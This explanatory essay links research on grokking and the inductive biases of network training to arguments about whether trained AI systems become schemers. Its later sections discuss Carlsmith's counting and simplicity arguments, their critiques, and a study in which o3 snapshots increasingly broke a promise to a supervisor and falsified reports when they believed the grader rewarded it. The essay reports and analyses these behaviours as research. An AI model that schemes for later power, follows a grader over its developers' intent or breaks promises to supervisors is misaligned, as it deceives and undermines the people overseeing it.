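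Step size can also determine whether a network memorises. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) studies modular addition with barely enough data to learn the rule. When trained with Adam on 20% of the possible sums modulo 127, the network found a general solution with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised the data with a step size of 0.005. Across 15 seeds, smaller steps were more likely to lead to general solutions near this data threshold.

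### When the answer depends on the stopping time

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, so a single run first memorises the data and later learns the rule. If we stop every run early, they all appear to have memorised, and if we stop them late, they all appear to have learned the rule. Since the delay varies between runs, stopping in between would produce a mixture, even if every run would have reached the same solution with more training.

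In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) asked which of these solutions is typical. They used a version of the Wang-Landau method to estimate how much of a one-layer transformer's parameter space gives each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They trained the network on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67, using half of all possible problems as training data.

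| Task, modulo 67 | Does AdamW training eventually generalise? | Do typical low-loss solutions generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | Yes | Yes |
| x² + y | Yes, with more difficulty | Yes |
| x³ + xy² + y | No | No |

On the two tasks that the network could learn, AdamW spent a long time at solutions that memorised the training data and were far from typical. There was no barrier between these and the generalising solutions, since the volume didn't dip and the training loss didn't rise between them. Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement. Training lowers the loss so quickly that the gradients almost vanish, after which the network drifts only slowly towards the typical solutions. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) proposes a similar theory, in which the network moves by a random walk.

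In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, a follow-up from the same group, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on training itself. They trained 20 networks on the second task, copied them at different times and added tiny random disturbances to the copies. Copies made at the start drifted apart, while copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes through the data stayed almost identical for a long time. The network's movement had also slowed by orders of magnitude. Randomly swapping a small share of the weights within each layer substantially shortened the delay, as did adding strong random noise. These results support the claim that slow movement causes the delay, but the experiments didn't measure volume.

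### Which solutions occupy more volume?

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, make the opposite claim about volume. They trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and argue that the memorising region is "entropically vast" because a network can store a table of answers in so many ways. The general solution depends on precisely matched weights and lies in a much sharper basin. In their account, AdamW can't settle there until gradient fluctuations have reduced its effective step size.

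This evidence concerns sharpness, the curvature in the steepest direction, whereas volume depends on every direction. Suppose basin A's curvature is 1,000 times basin B's in one direction, which makes A about 32 times narrower there. If A's curvature is half of B's in ten other directions, A is 32 times wider across those ten combined, and the two volumes are about equal. A network has many thousands of directions, so small differences in many of them can offset a large difference in one. The number of separate basins also matters.

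Acharya and Dhakal also found that adding random noise to plain SGD raised test accuracy to between 60% and 80% but never led to full generalisation, even after a million steps. This could be because general solutions occupy a small volume of parameter space, but slow movement through that space could also explain it.

The two claims conflict less than they appear to. Acharya and Dhakal say that memorising solutions take up less volume relative to general ones as the modulus grows, and that from about 67 upwards they take up too little to trap the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues measured the volume at 67, where both papers favour the general solutions. The papers disagree about smaller moduli such as 41, where nobody has measured the volume.

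Even at 67, the measurement depends on which weights it includes. Zhang and colleagues limited each layer's weights to roughly the range that normal training reaches. In a network with 100,000 weights, widening that range by 1% multiplies the total volume by about 10^432, so nearly all the volume lies close to the limits. When they instead fixed the overall size of the weights at a value that prevents most grokking, typical solutions still did slightly better than trained ones, but severe memorisation was no longer possible at that size, so this is only a partial check.

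Researchers could settle the question by measuring the total volume of memorising and general solutions in the same network, at the same training loss, for moduli from about 29 to 97 and for several limits on the weights. They could also start one random sampler from a memorising solution and another from a general one, restricting both to weights with equally low loss. Given enough time, both samplers should end up mostly in whichever region is larger. If the general solutions occupy more volume, training that stops early returns an atypical solution, and longer training brings it closer to a random draw from the low-loss weights. If the memorising solutions occupy more, a network that eventually learns the rule is atypical.

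## What follows for predictions about the goals of trained AI systems?

Some AI systems make plans and choose whichever plan best brings about some outcome. Many solutions fit the same training data, so a good record in training doesn't show which outcome a system is pursuing. Safety researchers worry most about a system that behaves well in training because good behaviour will later help it pursue something its developers never intended. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this scheming and lists three things it requires:

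- The model understands that it is in training and what the training rewards.
- It cares about what happens after the current episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well.
- It seeks reward now because it expects this to give it, or other AI systems, more power later.

Carlsmith contrasts schemers with three other kinds of model that can also score well.

| Kind of model | What it pursues | Why it scores well in training |
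|---|---|---|
| Training saint | The goal that training rewards, such as collecting gold coins | Achieving the goal earns the reward |
| Reward-seeker | High reward in the current episode | Reward is the goal |
| Misgeneralised model | Something that went along with reward in training | The two coincided |
| Schemer | An outcome after the episode | It expects reward now to bring power later |

If a schemer and a training saint give the same answer to every training prompt, they earn the same reward, so more training of the same kind would not separate them. The same was true of the earlier functions that differ from the target only on unusual inputs. To predict whether training will produce the schemer or the saint, we need to know how it selects among solutions that fit the training data.

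### Counting goals

Carlsmith's counting argument runs as follows:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to get high reward in training.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that get high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

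The step from 3 to 4 assumes that training draws at random from the models that fit, with about the same chance for each goal. It doesn't assume that training finds the best or simplest model. In the coin-toss example, the schemers correspond to the many sequences with about 60 heads.

Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled". He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use methods like those of 2023 to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. He describes such figures as gut guesses.

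### Simple goals

The simplicity argument reaches the same conclusion by another route:

1. Among models that score equally well, training favours the simpler ones.
2. A training saint's goal has to match what training rewards, and this may take a long description.
3. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, so it can be very short.
4. Training therefore favours a schemer with a short goal.

The assumption here is that training returns the simplest solution, or at least that a simpler solution is more probable. The number of schemers doesn't matter, because a single schemer with a short enough goal is sufficient.

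In a 2022 talk, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, developed this argument for the case where path dependence is low. He supported it with double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as networks get bigger, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. On Hubinger's reading, a network at the peak can fit the data in very few ways, while a much larger one can fit it in many, and training finds the "actually simplest" solution.

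However, training can find simpler fits in larger models without searching for short programs. In the earlier equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, a model with only the first weight has one solution, w₁ = 5, with a sum of squares of 25. If we add the second weight, gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2), with a sum of squares of 5. The larger model's solution is simpler by this measure because gradient descent reaches the solution closest to its starting point. Test performance could also improve past the peak if training picked a solution at random, as long as most of the volume added by extra weights belongs to good solutions. Double descent is therefore good evidence that some inductive bias has more influence in larger networks, but it doesn't show that this bias is a preference for short descriptions.

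The argument also compares the lengths of goals, while a preference for simple solutions would apply to the whole model. A schemer has to store its goal and also work out, in each situation, that earning reward serves that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that needs no such extra reasoning. So a preference for simplicity might favour a reward-seeker over a schemer. If training also favours computations with fewer steps, as a network's fixed depth might suggest, the schemer would be at a further disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on how much of the reasoning the model already needs for its ordinary work.

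### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the counting argument would also prove that neural networks never generalise. Overfitted functions far outnumber functions that generalise, because they can do almost anything on new inputs, whereas a function that generalises must give the right answers. By the same reasoning, we should expect training to return an overfitted function.

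Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions solve all 992, and the share of these that also solve more than half of the remaining problems was too small for their software to compute. Yet networks trained on the 992 problems generalise to new ones.

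Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. A fair die is equally likely to land on each face, but not to come to rest in each possible orientation, because it almost never balances on a corner. Likewise, assuming that every goal is equally likely is different from assuming that every pattern of behaviour is equally likely, and we have no particular reason to think either assumption describes SGD.

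They also reject the simplicity argument with a parody. Outside the training set, a network that outputs the same number for every input is simpler than one that adds correctly, so by the same reasoning a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting. This parody is weaker, because what matters is the simplicity of the whole function. A network that adds on the 992 training problems and outputs a constant everywhere else has to do the addition and also recognise those problems, which usually takes a longer description than addition alone.

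The overfitting objection defeats any argument that counts functions or goals without weighting them. The memorisation experiments also support the objection, since networks that can fit random labels still generalise when trained on true labels.

### Counting programs instead

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others replied that we should count programs, or settings of the weights, rather than functions. Many more of these implement a simple function than a complex one, as in the earlier example with the "END" marker.

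Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A random program then computes addition with a probability of about 2^(−1,000), or 10^(−301). A function unrelated to addition solves all 992 training problems by luck with a probability of about 10^(−4,267). Even if nearly every random program computed such a function, addition would still be about 10^3,966 times as probable as all the unrelated functions that fit combined. Weighted by probability, nearly all the solutions that fit therefore generalise.

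The corrected count rules out unrelated functions because they give wrong answers to the 992 problems. It does not rule out schemers in this way, because a schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal is, so the training data eliminate none of the scheming goals. One of the replies uses a deliberately absurd goal, maximising blackness, as an example. A capable enough system with that goal would still answer correctly in training, because that would be its best strategy.

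This reply depends on the system already being able to plan in this way. Even according to the reply, the counting argument provides negligible evidence about systems that can't. In those systems, a wrong goal often shows up in behaviour, and a few examples can remove it. Another comment in the discussion describes an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although astronomically many other rules would also have fitted the new episodes.

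### One compliant model and a thousand schemers

Even the corrected count gives no fixed answer, because the result depends on the weights. Suppose that one compliant model and 1,024 schemers all fit the training data. Each schemer has a different goal, and its full description is 10 bits longer than the compliant model's. As in the earlier count of functions by level of complexity, each model of K bits has a weight proportional to 2^(−aK), so the schemers' total weight is

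1,024 × 2^(−10a)

times that of the compliant model.

| a | Compliant model against any one schemer | Compliant model against all schemers | Chance that a random draw is a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 1 to 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32 | 97% |
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | equal | 50% |
| 1.5 | 32,768 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 3% |

The row for a = 0 is the original counting argument, in which complexity makes no difference. At a = 0.5, the compliant model is both the simplest and the most probable, so a learner that selected by either rule would be safe, but one that drew at random would almost always return a schemer. At a = 1.5, all three rules favour compliance.

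The tie at a = 1 explains why one of the replies treats counting and simplicity as a single argument. Imagine an unfinished program that ends "and the goal is", followed by 10 blank bits. Without the blanks, it is as long as the compliant model. Each of the 1,024 ways to fill in the blanks gives one of the schemers. The total weight of these 1,024 longer programs equals the weight of the short beginning, because a = 1 weights programs by the probability of writing them with coin tosses. At other values of a, the two weights differ.

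Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If every schemer needs 5 more bits for reasoning about its training, the compliant model is favoured by 32 to 1 at a = 1. If the compliant model's description is 10 bits longer than we supposed, the original schemers are favoured by 1,024 to 1. If a single schemer has a description 10 bits shorter than the compliant model's, it is the simplest and most probable model whenever a is above zero. Nobody has measured these lengths, or a, for a large language model, so estimates can differ widely. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

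### Do networks have goals to count?

These calculations treat a goal as a separate part of the model that we could swap for another while the rest kept working. Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that real systems are messier than this, with goals mixed up with habits and rules of thumb. Belrose and Pope go further, arguing that a network learns a collection of responses to different contexts and that a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, the number of goals we can name has no bearing on what training produces. The language models that did arithmetic with a bag of heuristics are consistent with this view, though arithmetic is a much narrower task than planning.

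Belrose and Pope compare the problem to a dispute in philosophy about what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at a fly. If the small black dots around a pond are nearly always flies, natural selection can't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at dots. They answer that selection doesn't need to, because the frog gets fed either way. They argue that SGD likewise only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet.

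This does weaken the argument from counting goals. But the disagreement over scheming is about situations that training didn't cover, such as a real opportunity to act without oversight, where the frogs would behave differently. Even a collection of heuristics would do something in those situations. We can ask, without using the word "goal", how much of the posterior belongs to functions that behave well in training and badly in those situations, but that question is no easier to answer.

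Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn smooth functions, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. Whether that change is abrupt depends on how similarity between inputs is measured. Two prompts can differ by a few words and still be far apart in a model's internal representation, especially if the difference matters for its other tasks.

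### Testing whether models follow the grader

Much of the later training of language models uses reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (usually a program) scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model could learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both strategies get the same score whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

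Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models seek reward by changing what they believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and a company leadership that prefers double ones. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. Giving the leadership the opposite preference matters because a model that only wanted to please the leadership might otherwise guess that the leadership agreed with the grader.

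The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. For the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, it identified the correct target in all four test environments. For the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of the four, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

They then applied it to four snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model became more inclined during the run to side with the grader against users, the leadership or European law, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main environments and smaller or uncertain in the other two.

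Another test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late snapshot's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a test about falsifying reports.

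These results show that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes about its grader. They are not evidence of scheming, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect a long-term goal. They may also not apply to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open language model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning.

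### Why traits spread

Training can make a trait more common because the trait itself earns reward, or because it helps with many tasks at once. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures behind such changes. This would let researchers test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

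One argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, an AI system can solve each task either by reasoning about reward, which is rare at the start, or by using skills specific to that task. If there is only one task, the specific skills may improve so quickly that reward-seeking loses its advantage before it has spread. With many tasks, every success of reward-seeking makes it more common in all of them, while each specific skill has to improve separately. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to outcompete the specific skills. This relationship was roughly a straight line when both quantities were plotted on logarithmic scales.

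The toy model partly builds in its conclusion by assuming that reward-seeking transfers well between tasks and that specific skills barely transfer. One commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably transfers well too, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore favour useful general skills at least as much as reward-seeking.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method for predicting the results of training, borrowed from population genetics. The method uses two measures, how often a behaviour occurs before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The developers fitted one learning constant to a single run and compared the predicted gains with the actual gains across 318 runs. Using both measures together made the predictions of changes in behaviour more accurate.

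In the simplest equation of this kind, each batch of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a fixed factor. Suppose behaviour X starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against the model's usual behaviour, and each batch raises those odds by 1%. Behaviour Y starts at 1 to 1,000,000, but its odds rise by 2% per batch.

| Batches of training | Share of attempts with X | Share of attempts with Y |
|---|---|---|
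| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 12% | 1.7% |
| 700 | 34% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 95% |

X is ahead for the first 700 batches because it started out more common. Y then overtakes it because it earns more reward. A behaviour that never occurs in any attempt can't spread, however much reward it would earn. So to predict how the finished model will behave, we need to know how common each behaviour is at the start, how much reward it earns and how long training lasts.

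### Prior, volume or path?

The Beam results support a form of selection by prior. A behaviour's final odds are its starting odds multiplied by a factor that grows with reward. Belrose and Pope note that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is a form of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and reward as the evidence. But this prior describes how often an already trained language model behaves in a certain way. It comes mostly from the text and examples the model has learned from, and may have little to do with how often random weights compute a function. The experiments on random networks measured only the latter, so they can't supply the starting odds.

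Evidence for selection by volume comes from an agent far simpler than a language model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that the learning coefficient λ governs how a posterior over policies (the rules by which an agent picks its actions) concentrates. It therefore predicts that training should start with simple policies that earn far less than the best possible reward and move on to complex policies that come closer to it. An agent trained in a grid-like game progressed in such steps, and λ rose each time the agent's shortfall in reward dropped. This matches the free-energy formula, in which a more accurate region overtakes a larger one, but it would also match an optimiser that learns easy things first.

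Other evidence suggests that the path training takes matters. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times, letting it choose its own reward for each answer. All the runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models differed widely. Some claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to a political party and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Because the model set its own rewards, small early differences could reinforce themselves, so runs with a fixed grader might vary much less. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar self-reinforcing effect, in which the starting point influences what reinforcement learning produces.

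The o3 results don't favour any of these explanations. They come from snapshots of a single run, so they can't show whether another run would have produced the same result. The rise in reward-seeking fits the idea that traits useful in many environments spread, but a prior, a larger volume or an accident early in the run could each have produced it too. Apollo Research's framework explains which pressures act on a trait during training, but it doesn't show that the trained model is typical of the models that would have earned the same reward.

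Path dependence would also change the argument about scheming. If a schemer appeared early and protected its goal by earning high reward, it might persist even if training would otherwise favour a different model. Carlsmith questions whether this would work, because training keeps adjusting the weights and might change the goal too. Training also changes a model in small steps, so reward can drive a non-scheming model to become a schemer only if the steps along the way also raise reward. A total over finished models, whether weighted by length or by volume, leaves out both considerations.

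### From image labels to goals

The studies of small networks rule out predictions based only on the number of bad goals, because training doesn't give every function that fits the data the same chance of being learned. A bias toward simple functions isn't reassuring on its own either, since the chaotic networks had one and still usually returned complex functions.

Neither the experiments on random sampling nor the volume estimates can supply the weights for a count of goals. SGD closely matched random sampling on test images like the training images, but goals matter most on inputs unlike the training data. The volume estimates are far too coarse. In the example with a thousand schemers, a difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

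The closest parallel to goals is the networks that turned statements into questions, because runs with identical scores sometimes learned opposite rules. If goals vary in the same way, a developer who finds that one trained system is safe can't assume from identical scores that the next run of the same procedure will also produce a safe one.

Researchers could test this more directly by starting many reinforcement-learning runs from one model, with different seeds and a fixed grader, and applying Højmark's method to each finished model. If the share of reward-seekers depended on the starting odds and the rewards, but not on the optimiser or the order of the tasks, selection by prior would describe well how such traits arise. If the share changed with the order of the tasks, developers would have to follow each run to know what it had produced.
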